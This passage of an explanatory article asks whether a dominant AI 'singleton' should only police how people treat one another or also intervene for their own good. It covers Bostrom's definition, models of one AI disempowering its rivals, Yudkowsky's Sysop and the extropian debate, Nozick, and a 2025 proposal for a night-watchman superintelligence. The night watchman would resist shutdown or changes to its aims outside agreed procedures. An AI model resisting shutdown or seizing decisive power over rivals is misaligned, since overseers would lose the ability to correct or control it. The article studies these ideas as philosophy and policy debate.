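# Should a dominant superintelligence only police how people treat one another, or also step into their lives for their own good?

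## What a singleton is, and the ways it could use its power

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands above all others and nobody can overthrow it. The term comes up mostly in writing about advanced artificial intelligence, because a sufficiently capable AI is one of the things that might become such an agency. An AI singleton that cared about people could limit itself to stopping them from attacking, robbing and coercing one another, or it could also step in when someone was about to ruin only their own life. Writers on AI and the long-term future have disagreed about which it should do since around 2001, and they draw on a much older disagreement about what a government may do to citizens for their own good.

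### Singletons and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) takes the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. On his definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

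The agency need not be a machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a moral code whose followers must treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow such a code and can check on each other, everyone else is better off joining. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society, it is a singleton. A treaty that its signatories could enforce worldwide would presumably also qualify, though Bostrom does not list one.

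The definition specifies what a singleton can do, but not how much it actually does. A singleton might direct every detail of life, or it might contain a vast number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent one could be almost undetectable from day to day, "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantees security and does little more. The definition therefore covers both a singleton that only keeps the peace and one that looks after people.

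Bostrom thinks a singleton could provide the coordination needed to end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for space, and stop one state or clique from using a decisive technology against everyone else. The danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Today a badly run country loses ground to its rivals, its people emigrate, and they can see from neighbouring countries that things could be different. A bad singleton would face none of that pressure, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. A mistake about how far it should intervene in people's lives could last as long.

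Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gives the classic definition of superintelligence: an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted humans at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgement and dealing with people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher standard. Its superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. It may consist of millions of copies running at once, but it is still neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit it. A superintelligent ruler could therefore still be wrong about the person it was trying to help.

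### Would there be only one?

Many people who work on AI expect the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, to become dominant. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the research that improves AI. From then on, a small lead will grow, because the better system also improves faster. The leader will then build weapons and defences that no rival can match, and use them to shut down every competing project.

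Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, reduced the question to a race between attack and defence. In their simplest model the first AI needs some time AT to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival. The second AI needs time DT to prepare a defence, and it starts late, by a lag LT. Both also need the same start-up time TT before they can plan anything. The attack comes at TT + AT and the defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. TT cancels, and a single AI is left on top whenever

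AT < LT + DT.

If a rival starts fifteen days after the leader and needs ten days to build its defence, it survives an attack that takes the leader thirty days to prepare, but not one that takes twenty. The leader has the advantage because the rival must make up its lag as well as build its defence. The model also makes the strong assumptions that there are only two AIs and one round, that attacks always succeed against an undefended target, and that the AIs don't bargain.

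The doubters think the lag will be short and that a short lag will not be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI could give overwhelming superiority over an opponent with today's systems but not over one who is only slightly behind. Recent figures are consistent with a short lag. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a shrinking gap between the top models, and the United Nations University noted that as of March 2026 six American and Chinese developers were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard that rates models much as chess federations rate players. But these figures compare released models from a time when people still did much of the research. If the dominance doctrine is right about what happens once people play a smaller part, a narrow gap beforehand doesn't mean the gap will stay narrow.

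Others doubt that superintelligence will be one giant mind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always grown out of social organisation. They expect billions of humans and far more AI agents to work in shifting combinations, with some AI systems checking others. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, expect deep breakthroughs to come from diverse teams of AI agents, because such teams search more widely and settle less quickly on a wrong answer. Both arguments are mainly about where capability comes from, and a million different agents that answered to one authority would still form a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

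No such ruler exists, nor does the kind of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The debate about how a singleton should behave also assumes that the AI is benevolent and works as its makers intended, which is a lot to assume. Amadori and colleagues describe a second camp, the extinction doctrine, whose members think humanity is not on track to keep control of superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a world where one new AI in ten shares humanity's values. If a single AI takes over in that world, humanity has roughly a one in ten chance of a good outcome, and the debate over peacekeepers and guardians concerns only that case.

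### Paternalism and the harm principle

Paternalism is the usual name for interfering with people for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, does so without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. "Without consent" is wider than "against Y's wishes", since Y may not know about the interference. If an AI secretly lied to a man to keep him from a choice he would regret, it would be acting paternalistically even though he never objected.

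Dworkin distinguishes soft from hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody present speaks his language well enough to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to stop him anyway.

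Paternalists also disagree about what kind of mistake justifies stepping in. Suppose someone jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground. He has the facts wrong, so what Dworkin calls a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, the objection is to his values, and only a strong paternalist may interfere.

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument against all but soft paternalism. His harm principle holds that the only good reason to use power over an adult against his will is to prevent harm to others. The man's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Others may reason with him, plead with him or warn him, but not compel him. Mill excluded children, who still need protection from their own actions. The principle also protects conduct that affects other people, provided they take part with "free, voluntary,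 and undeceived consent". This condition is close to the interaction-only rule, under which a singleton acts only when one agent affects another without consent.

Mill opposed public interference in private conduct partly because outsiders know too little. He wrote that the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can, so when the public interferes, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. Much of this argument fails if a superintelligence knows people better than they know themselves, as it might. But Mill also thought that a person's own way of laying out his life is best "because it is his own mode", and that reason holds however much the ruler knows.

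### A man who wants to edit his brain

Suppose a man wants to alter his brain so that he feels constant pleasure and never wants anything else. He is an adult of sound mind, and nobody has talked him into it. He has no children or debts, which matters because Mill would let society hold him to his duties to family or creditors. Once he has made the change, he will never ask to reverse it, because he would have to want something else to ask.

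Under the interaction-only rule, the singleton lets him do it, and lets a willing surgeon help him for a fee. It would act if the surgeon had lied about the operation, or if someone had threatened the man into it. It would also stop his brother from locking him in a cellar until he changes his mind. This is roughly the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night watchman" state, with an AI as the watchman.

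A singleton that only withholds the means would refuse to build the device or explain the surgery, but would leave him free to work it out for himself. It is unclear whether this interferes with him at all. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share with a sibling. The child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to say what liberty he has lost. The man may likewise have no claim on the singleton's help. But Mill, in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, argued that a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differs from a ban "only in degree". If nobody except the singleton could ever perform the operation, its refusal would prevent the operation as effectively as a ban. If it also prevents willing surgeons from offering the operation, it is interfering as well as withholding help.

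Another singleton might leave this man alone and change the background rules, the stable general features of the world that hold for everyone. For example, it could make every edit to a brain wear off after a month. He would get his month of bliss, wake up with his old wants, and be able to decide again. The rule doesn't single him out, and he can plan around it as he plans around gravity. But it also burdens other people. A woman who edits away her chronic depression would have to repeat the procedure every month, because a rule that made an exception for her would no longer be a background rule.

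A persuading singleton can tell the man what it expects his life to be like, remind him of what he will stop caring about, and suggest a version he could reverse. It might also use what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a nudge, which changes how options are presented without removing any, for instance by listing the reversible edit first. If he still wants the permanent one, it does not stop him. Mill would approve of at least the talking. But an AI with social skills far beyond any human's might win every such conversation, and it is not obvious how much of the man's choice would then be left.

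The remaining singleton forbids the operation. A soft paternalist would want the singleton to stop him only long enough to check that he understands it and that the decision is really his. Both are true, so soft paternalism would then require letting him proceed. Continuing to forbid the operation would be hard paternalism, of the strong kind, because he has made no mistake about the facts but has an aim that most people find appalling.

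One argument for the ban rests on autonomy, the same value its opponents appeal to. Dworkin notes that one can oppose mind-destroying drugs for the sake of autonomy, since the person who takes them loses the ability to choose anything later. Mill reasoned similarly about a man who sells himself into slavery, arguing that freedom does not include being "free not to be free". The brain edit looks worse than slavery in this respect, because a slave can still want to leave. The parallel is imperfect, though, because Mill was defending the law's refusal to enforce a contract, which requires no force against the would-be slave, whereas stopping a man from altering his own brain requires restraining him.

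If the man instead wants to perform the edit on his neighbour, who has not agreed to it, every one of these singletons stops him. The interaction-only singleton does so because its rule is meant for this sort of case. The others differ from it only over what a person may do to himself, and they all still protect people from each other. The one that withholds means and the one that persuades would both go beyond those methods to stop him. The one that works through background rules might have made it physically impossible to edit a brain without its owner's agreement, in which case the attempt fails.

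It makes no difference if the man sincerely believes that the operation would make his neighbour happier. He is then a hard paternalist, and the singleton is protecting the neighbour from him. But if the neighbour hears about the plan and asks for the operation, the singletons disagree in the same way as before.

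## The first proposal: an AI that enforces consent and otherwise does what people ask

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI. Most of it is about how to build an AI that would want to help people and would keep wanting to as it rewrote its own code. But Yudkowsky (2001) also described what such an AI might do if it ended up in charge of everything. It would stop people from doing anything to one another without consent, and otherwise do what they asked. He called it the Sysop, short for "system operator".

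Yudkowsky expected a single self-improving AI to become superintelligent so quickly that it would have nearly absolute physical power, whether or not it used that power. To those who thought no friendly AI would accept such power, he replied that being able to do anything is different from ordering people about. He thought humans are right to fear concentrated power because evolution gave them a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI would not have that tendency unless something put it there. He acknowledged that his case for letting the AI take power depended on this claim.

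### From guide to operating system

The AI would start out as what Yudkowsky called a Transition Guide. It would safely develop dangerous technologies, especially nanotechnology, and would have to decide how much of the future it should determine. If it concluded that people needed lasting protection from one another, it would build a Sysop or become one.

The Sysop would then sweep the Earth with microscopic machines and make everyone alive an offer. They could upload, moving their minds onto computers, and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, one share for each person then living. Or they could stay on Earth as they were, either permanently or while they thought about it. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the Solar System's matter only once, because uploaded people could copy themselves so fast that repeated divisions would leave everyone destitute within seconds. Anyone who wanted to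 create a new person would have to give that person enough to live on.

From then on, the Sysop would control all the matter in the Solar System, much as an operating system controls a computer's hardware. To write to the disk, a program must send a request through an interface called an API, and the operating system either carries it out or returns an error. People would control their own property through the Sysop in the same way.

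Yudkowsky called the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself" in his glossary. If a woman asks the Sysop for something that concerns only her own body, mind or property, the Sysop does it, even if she wants to become a superintelligence herself. If her request would kill, harm or alter someone else, the Sysop carries it out only with that person's explicit permission. It also refuses any request for more than her share of the Solar System.

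This kind of enforcement needs no police. A man who hated any appearance of interference might never notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky mentioned no further penalty, and none seems necessary, since the man could no more fire the laser than violate the conservation of momentum. Yudkowsky admitted that the error message sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful AI need not meddle.

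### Why one Sysop would cover everything

Yudkowsky took much of his imagery from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in independent communities called polises. He complained that Egan never explained why the polises were all peaceful. If attack is easier than defence at the limits of technology, one aggressive polis will eventually destroy everyone it can reach. If defence is easier, the rulers of some polis can create and torture trillions of people, and no one outside can stop them.

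He compared letting every new AI found its own polis to turning over a deck of cards, where the ace of spades eventually comes up. A single Sysop underneath all the communities would prevent both outcomes. It would be present even on an Earth whose people had refused uploading, so that nobody there could build an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

This is a strong argument against a world of many unsupervised AIs, but it assumes that the Sysop will be good. A bad Sysop would turn the whole Solar System into a torture polis, with nobody outside it. Yudkowsky responds to this problem in the rest of his document, which is about how to make sure that the first AI is friendly.

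### What people could do to themselves

The Sysop's rules come from what Yudkowsky called volition-based Friendliness, where volition means what a person wants and decides for themselves. A friendly AI must not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to do something about any it sees. It should also try to fulfil people's requests. On this view, death might be wrong only when somebody doesn't want to die. The AI can let each person decide most questions about what is good for them.

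The Sysop proposal requires more of an AI than the interaction-only rule does. On SL4, another mailing list where people argued about the Sysop, Jeff Bone (2001) cited an actuarial estimate that people free of disease, old age and deliberate violence would still die in accidents after about 600 years on average. An AI that acted only when one agent affected another would leave people to die in earthquakes. The Sysop would try to save anyone who wanted to live, and it would work for people as well as guard them.

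So the man who wants to edit his brain for permanent bliss could ask the Sysop instead of a surgeon, and the Sysop would presumably do it because the request concerns only himself. Yudkowsky hoped that people would keep growing in intelligence and strength of personality, which he thought better than "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures", but he didn't propose that the Sysop should force them to. He took a similar view of suicide, writing that "in all probability" nobody should be able to interfere with a person who chooses death.

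Yudkowsky was less sure about people who can no longer choose. In Egan's *Diaspora*, a citizen who goes mad can spend tens of thousands of years in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose death, because the polis makes intervention without consent impossible. The narrator calls this the price of autonomy. The passage had affected Yudkowsky's whole train of thought about the future, but when he reprinted it he added sceptical questions in brackets, asking whether the citizen hadn't seen the madness coming and why the citizen hadn't authorised help in advance.

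An advance authorisation would let the Sysop treat the citizen without overriding anybody. It wouldn't help a citizen who had never given one, and it is unclear what should happen if the citizen gave one and then withdrew it after going mad. Under volition-based Friendliness, the AI should try to do something about the citizen's suffering because it is involuntary, but it can't alter the citizen's mind without permission. Yudkowsky regarded such cases as "fine detail". He also wrote "defined how?" in brackets after the word "consent" and left the question open.

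Respect for volition was only the AI's starting point. Yudkowsky expected the AI to work out a fuller morality from the psychology that nearly all humans share, and to correct its programmers' mistakes. He thought the result would probably still centre on volition. Bill Hibbard objected in *SIAI critique* that, under this plan, nobody could determine what "friendliness" meant until a superintelligence existed. If he was right, nobody could check in advance what the Sysop would count as harm or consent.

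### Why extropians were both attracted and offended

Much of the early argument about the Sysop took place on the mailing list of the Extropians. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. In *The Extropian Creed*, Ben Goertzel (2000) described them as a group centred in California that wanted to develop every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. Yudkowsky belonged to their organisation, the Extropy Institute.

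The institute's president, Max More, set out what extropians had in common in *The Extropian Principles*. More (1996) included "Spontaneous Order" among his five principles, meaning order that grows out of people's voluntary dealings without anyone planning it, as prices do in a market. He rejected coercion even for the "paternalistic protection of the individual". In version 3.0 (1998), he replaced Spontaneous Order with "Open Society", made self-direction a separate principle, and wrote that extropians "seek neither to rule nor to be ruled".

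An extropian could find much to like in the Sysop. It would let people live indefinitely and upgrade themselves as they pleased, and it would never coerce them for their own good. It might also solve an old problem for libertarians. A list member posting as "Reason" argued that libertarian societies are impossible, because maintaining one would require using force on everyone who wanted to found another kind. Brian Atkins (2001) suggested that the Sysop might do the enforcing. Another member, Eugene Leitl, mocked the suggestion by saying he preferred the Santa scenario.

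Yudkowsky also argued for the Sysop on grounds of survival. In March 2000, in a thread called *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, he imagined a thousand people who all want to become superintelligences and fight it out. Each has a 0.1% chance of winning. If a trusted Sysop has even a 30% chance of working, each of them is three hundred times better off with it. The 30% was only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out other possible outcomes. His opponent proposed a balance of terror or escape to another star, but Yudkowsky thought neither would work against a superintelligence. When the opponent asked to be the peacekeeper himself, Yudkowsky said he didn't trust him and couldn't see his source code.

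But the Sysop was also the sort of central authority that More had warned against. More opposed dangerous concentrations of coercive power because such power corrupts, and Yudkowsky replied that it corrupts humans specifically. More also argued that no group of experts can understand and control a society "composed of other individuals like themselves". That argument has less force against a superintelligence, which is not much like the individuals it governs. Another of More's conditions is harder for the Sysop to meet. He accepted strict, hierarchical communities within an open society as long as individuals were free to leave, and it was not obvious that anyone could leave the Sysop.

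### Objections and replies

In *Sysop vs. Liberty* (March 2001), Gordon Worley complained that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with computing matter built by his own nanobots. He thought most of history's problems came from people trying to control resources that belonged to others. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage, though he considered either better than the present, which he called a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

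Yudkowsky's standing challenge to critics like Worley was to name a specific action that people ought to be free to take but that a Sysop would forbid. He rejected "having nanobots fully under my control" as too intangible. This requirement rules out Worley's complaint without answering it, because Worley minded having to go through the Sysop at all, even if it never refused him anything. In *Creating Friendly AI*, three months later, Yudkowsky conceded that such feelings could count. If the frustration of people who simply hate Sysops outweighed the misery of people in torture polises, he wrote, a friendly AI would have to leave humanity in separate civilisations. He thought a Sysop could keep the frustration small by staying out of sight.

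Robert Bradbury (2001) took up the challenge with a deliberately nasty example, in which he would manufacture a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and had a built-in memory of giving informed consent. Yudkowsky answered, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure." It looked evil to him, but he allowed that there might be a loophole, or even that nothing was wrong with it. His uncertainty is understandable, because the Sysop's test is whether the person agrees, and here Bradbury would have manufactured her agreement along with her. To refuse him, the Sysop would need a standard for which wants are really a person's own, and it couldn't get one just by asking her.

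Justin Corwin's example was a game theory experiment in which he wanted to simulate some minds of roughly human intelligence, most of which would get hurt, and delete them all at the end. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to find out that he was a simulation and therefore had no rights. Corwin would have to run the experiment in too little detail to create any people. This seems right if simulated people are people, but it means that the Sysop has to observe what happens inside everyone's computers, even though it would let people do almost anything at home.

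Corwin also asked why he couldn't just leave. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would have to build his starship from matter in the Solar System, all of which would be under the Sysop. Anything he made with the tools he took along would be under it too, so the Sysop would arrive with him. Yudkowsky added that Corwin wouldn't notice it until he tried to torture somebody.

Jim Fehlinger (2001) worried about the very long term. To stay in control, the Sysop would have to be able to out-think any coalition of its subjects, so it would have to keep growing as they grew more intelligent. Over an eternity, it might change in some way nobody had foreseen. Fehlinger asked whether one person could then escape into a separate universe, whether two friends could go together, and whether everyone could agree to leave the Sysop behind. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would have programmed the AI to be a Sysop.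 It would be a friendly superintelligence that had judged this arrangement to be best, and if some catastrophe broke the arrangement, it would give up the role and people could go. He considered such a catastrophe totally implausible. People could therefore leave once the AI agreed that the Sysop had failed, which is a much weaker right to leave than the one More had in mind.

Anders Sandberg made the most developed criticism that August. Atkins had asked what stable state there could be apart from a Sysop or total death. In *Sysops and enlightened despots*, Sandberg (2001) answered that stable states are dead states. He preferred a society that keeps growing and reorganising itself, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He conceded that this alternative was messy and hard to analyse.

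Sandberg's first argument was that an enlightened despot needs to know everyone's preferences, and no human ruler can. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the whole of society does, and it would have to become more complex whenever any part of society did. Either growth would stop, or society would spend most of its resources on monitoring itself. This objection seems stronger against an AI that looks after people than against one that enforces consent, because the Sysop can wait for people to tell it what they want. But the Sysop still has to watch for harm everywhere, so the objection applies to it too.

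He also argued that no finite amount of computation can establish whether certain threats are dangerous, so the Sysop would have to either confine people to what it knew to be safe or let some of these risks through. And it might run into something lethal while searching for threats, after its own restrictions had kept people from spreading out far enough for some to survive. An AI that only claimed to improve people's chances could accept the first point. The second is more troubling because the protection itself could make a disaster worse.

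Someone replied in the same thread that the Sysop would warn everyone it could, would exist only if a friendly AI had decided it was the best option, and that the AI could change its mind later. Yudkowsky had said much the same to Fehlinger. This addresses mistakes that the AI can recognise in time, but Sandberg was talking about dangers it could not recognise in time.

In December 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that the Sysop Scenario was a prediction and not a decision, and that the first friendly superintelligence would judge whether anything like it was necessary. He found the scenario useful mainly because it showed at least one imaginable way to keep people safe from one another's technology. In another post that month he lost patience with the argument and wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked."

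In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a friendly AI should aim at. He later gave up the view that a benevolent AI should simply offer people options and do as they ask, and came to argue that some options are dangerous even to offer. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictured a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world and then fades into the background.

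## A night watchman that keeps the peace and leaves the rest alone

The Sysop would have kept people from harming one another and also carried out their wishes. Other writers would have a singleton only keep the peace. Their model is the night-watchman state. The German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle coined that name in the 1860s to mock liberals who wanted the state to guard property and do little else. Robert Nozick later defended such a state, and recent proposals for an AI peacekeeper take the name from him.

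### Nozick's minimal state

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from the claim that people have rights and there are things nobody may do to them. The state may protect its citizens against force, theft and fraud, and enforce their contracts. Nozick called this the minimal state and thought any larger one would violate someone's rights. In particular, a state may not force some citizens to help others, and it may not forbid people anything for their own good.

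Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as a goal to promote. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is burning down part of a town and will stop only if the authorities punish somebody. An official who wanted as few rights violations as possible might punish a man he knew to be innocent. Nozick thought this would be wrong, because it would violate the man's rights, even if it prevented more violations by the mob. A superintelligence could face choices like this all the time. If its goal were to minimise murders, it might lock up people it expected to kill, or calm their tempers while they slept. If it treated rights as limits, it would have much less room to intervene before a crime.

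Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to a catastrophe. This gap is awkward for anyone applying his theory to AI, since most of the AI proposals are meant to prevent catastrophes.

He also had to explain how a state could get a monopoly on force without violating rights. He imagined people without a government who hire protection agencies until one agency dominates the territory. Some people never join and prefer to enforce their own rights. The dominant agency may stop them from using unreliable methods against its clients, but it then has to compensate them for what they lose, which it can do by protecting them too. It is then a minimal state, though nobody set out to found one. By the same reasoning, an AI that forbade everyone else to build a rival would owe them compensation.

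A minimal state would let the man edit his brain for permanent bliss, though Nozick would probably have advised him against it. In his best-known thought experiment, a machine gives its user any experience he likes, and Nozick argued that we have good reasons not to plug in. But those reasons don't entitle the state to stop the man. Unlike Mill, Nozick even believed a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

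### Communities that people can leave

In the last part of the book, Nozick asked why anyone should find such a small state inspiring. He listed a few dozen people, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner and Gandhi, and said he thought no one kind of life could be best for all of them. Utopia would therefore have to be a framework in which people can start their own communities, join others that will have them, and leave when they like.

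He asked the reader to work out what such communities would look like by imagining that they could create any world and fill it with people. Everyone in that world can do the same, and can leave for a world they like better. If you invent a world whose people adore you and do all your work, they will leave. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another they would rather live in, so in a stable world nobody can exploit anyone for long.

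The communities don't have to be libertarian. Members can agree to restrictions that the state has no right to impose, so one town might ban alcohol and another might share all its income. The framework therefore allows paternalism that people sign up for. But a right to leave at any moment limits how much good that paternalism can do. A gambler who moves to a town without casinos so that he can't gamble can still leave when the urge is strongest.

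Nozick admitted that real communities would differ from the ones in his thought experiment. They might attack their neighbours, keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, or refuse to let them leave. He therefore expected a central authority to prevent invasions and decide disputes that communities couldn't resolve peacefully. Children troubled him more, because somebody has to tell them what other ways of life exist, and their parents may have chosen the community to keep them from finding out.

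The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of undiscovered islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Religious conservatives, social justice activists and followers of Ayn Rand each settle an island and live by their own rules. A central government oversees the islands but has only a few tasks, chiefly to prevent wars, to guarantee that anyone can leave an island, and to protect children, who did not choose where they live.

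Even this short list requires a good deal of power. To guarantee that people can leave, the government has to be able to meet them against the wishes of their island's rulers and find out in private whether they want to go. To protect children, it has to decide what they must learn and what their parents may not do to them, so no island can raise its children entirely in its own way. On everything else, an islander who dislikes the rules has to move or put up with them.

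### The 2025 proposal for an AI night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, proposes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) keep the peace. The author, who works on AI alignment, wrote it after spending a week at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinking about what people should do with an aligned AI. The author later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered almost the same idea, under almost the same name, in 2022.

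The proposal is meant for a world in which the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war is possible, and researchers have more or less worked out how to make an AI trustworthy. The author thinks such a world would still be dangerous. If many people had powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only one country had it, a rival that was falling behind might start a nuclear war before it was too late. The night watchman could be the central part of a treaty that ends the race.

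The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime, including single murders, to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed because the night watchman was far more powerful. The author thinks it would then be rational for Russia to back down. If Russia went ahead anyway, the night watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

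To do this, the night watchman has to observe the world. It could easily see an army massing on a border, and the author guesses that a bioterrorist in a basement would be harder to spot, but not very much harder. One commenter suggested that AI inspectors would have an advantage over human police, who need limits on searches partly because they enforce many laws and can't forget what they see. An AI could search only for self-replicating weapons, report only those, and then have its memory wiped. Another commenter replied that people would have little reason to believe the searches were so narrow, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other things once they had begun.

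The biggest threat would be another superintelligence. The night watchman would either block any training run that might produce one or audit the resulting system, which might mean overseeing the whole training process. Because countries will want better AI, the night watchman would keep improving itself. The stronger it became, the stronger the systems it could safely let others build. Permitting these systems resembles the compensation that Nozick's dominant agency owes the people it restrains, except that the countries could never catch up with the night watchman.

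Before anyone switched on the night watchman, the major powers would agree on a written account of its duties. They would also need a way to check that it had learned those duties and had no hidden back door. Unforeseen disputes about the rules could go to a panel of humans, AIs, or humans with AI advisers, much as courts interpret statutes. The night watchman could also resolve them itself, by simulating a chosen panel or by working out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power. The bargaining method would favour the stronger powers whenever the rules were unclear.

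The night watchman would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims outside the agreed procedures. The world's major powers could amend its duties or retire it only by consensus. The author doesn't want the rules to name those powers, because the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years. Rose Hadshar compared a fixed list to an old treaty that still gave significant power to the Vatican. Requiring consensus keeps one alliance from capturing the night watchman, but it also lets any major power that benefits from a bad rule keep it in force.

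The author suggests that if no single system could win enough trust, a Chinese night watchman might oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. The two would need a way to settle disagreements, for example if the American one tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to stop it from intervening.

### How minimal is the list?

The night watchman does less than Nozick's state in one respect, because it mostly protects countries and not the people in them. It wouldn't stop the man from editing his brain, but it also wouldn't stop his government from banning the operation, or his brother from locking him in a cellar. Those matters stay with national governments, which may be as paternalistic as they like. The proposal also includes no general right to leave a country, though Nozick and Alexander both relied on such a right to restrain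 bad communities.

In other respects the night watchman does more, such as blocking premature claims to space. The author imagines that in 1700 England had traded all its parts of Canada to the other major powers for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. The author argues that nobody today should honour that treaty, because the powers of 1700 couldn't speak for everyone alive now and didn't understand how much they were giving up. If a country now bought a large part of the universe and sent out probes to settle it, the night watchman should stop the probes.

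A peacekeeper could accept the point about people who had no say, since the deal takes something from them without their consent. The point about ignorance is closer to soft paternalism, because cancelling a bargain on that ground protects one party from its own mistake. A commenter thought the whole duty unnecessary, citing the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, in which Spain and Portugal divided the non-European world between them. They often renegotiated it, and most other countries ignored it. But other countries could ignore it because nobody was strong enough to enforce it. Self-replicating probes might defend a claim to a galaxy much better than Spain defended its half of the world.

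The night watchman is also supposed to prevent lock-in, meaning arrangements that nobody could later undo, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power forever. This is hard to combine with leaving countries alone, because the night watchman would have to judge how a country governs itself before acting against a dictator who has invaded nobody. One commenter asked who could intervene if a state began killing an ethnic minority and the minority tried to secede. The night watchman would presumably stop the killing, since preventing genocide is on the list, but it is unclear whether it would let the minority leave with its land.

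Finally, the night watchman would prevent extortion and other underhanded ways of negotiating. The author's example is the United States telling Muslim countries to sign a deal or see it publish drawings of Muhammad. Nozick might have agreed to such a rule. He argued that a blackmailer sells nothing of value, because the victim would be just as well off if the blackmailer didn't exist. But a great deal of ordinary bargaining uses leverage too. If a country threatens to withdraw an aid programme or close its markets, the other side may be better or worse off than if that country didn't exist, depending on how far back the comparison starts. An AI that policed these threats would end up deciding which deals between countries were fair.

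The author expects the powers to settle such questions by compromise, as the American states did when they wrote their constitution, and mentions the slave trade as one of the sticking points. That precedent is worrying because the compromise kept Congress from banning the trade until 1808, harming people who had no part in the negotiations. Similarly, the author says China might join only if the agreement made an exception for Taiwan, which would be sad but perhaps necessary.

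### What replaces war as the last resort?

A night watchman that only prevented war would still change who gets what. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* attributed this to each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, meaning what it can fall back on if talks fail. Today, countries can ultimately resort to war. If the night watchman rules that out, the outcome of negotiations depends heavily on what countries can fall back on instead.

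Suppose a small country dams a river and leaves its much stronger neighbour short of water. Without a night watchman, the neighbour can threaten to bomb the dam, so the two countries will probably share the water. If the watchman forbids the bombing, the small country can refuse to share. That outcome may be better or worse, but the watchman has brought it about without taking a view on who should have the water.

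The commenter suggested that on Earth the fallback could be whatever people get under present property rights without war. Unclaimed resources in space have no such starting point. If the night watchman lets the first arrival keep a star, it favours whoever has the fastest rockets. Requiring general agreement before anyone takes one would give every country a veto. A major power might also refuse to sign if it expected to do worse under the new fallback than without a night watchman. The founders might therefore have to decide at the outset some of the hardest questions about the future, which the author had hoped to leave to wiser people later.

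The author replies to worries about lock-in by saying that the night watchman's role is narrow, because it "just keeps the peace" and doesn't allocate the universe. The bargaining argument weakens this reply, but it doesn't show that a night watchman would be worse than an arms race, in which the fallback is a war that might kill everyone.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is also about space, and proposes sending a superintelligent peacekeeper with every colony. The alternative, which Forethought calls galactic anarchy, is for settlers to spread out and set up whatever societies they like with no authority above them.

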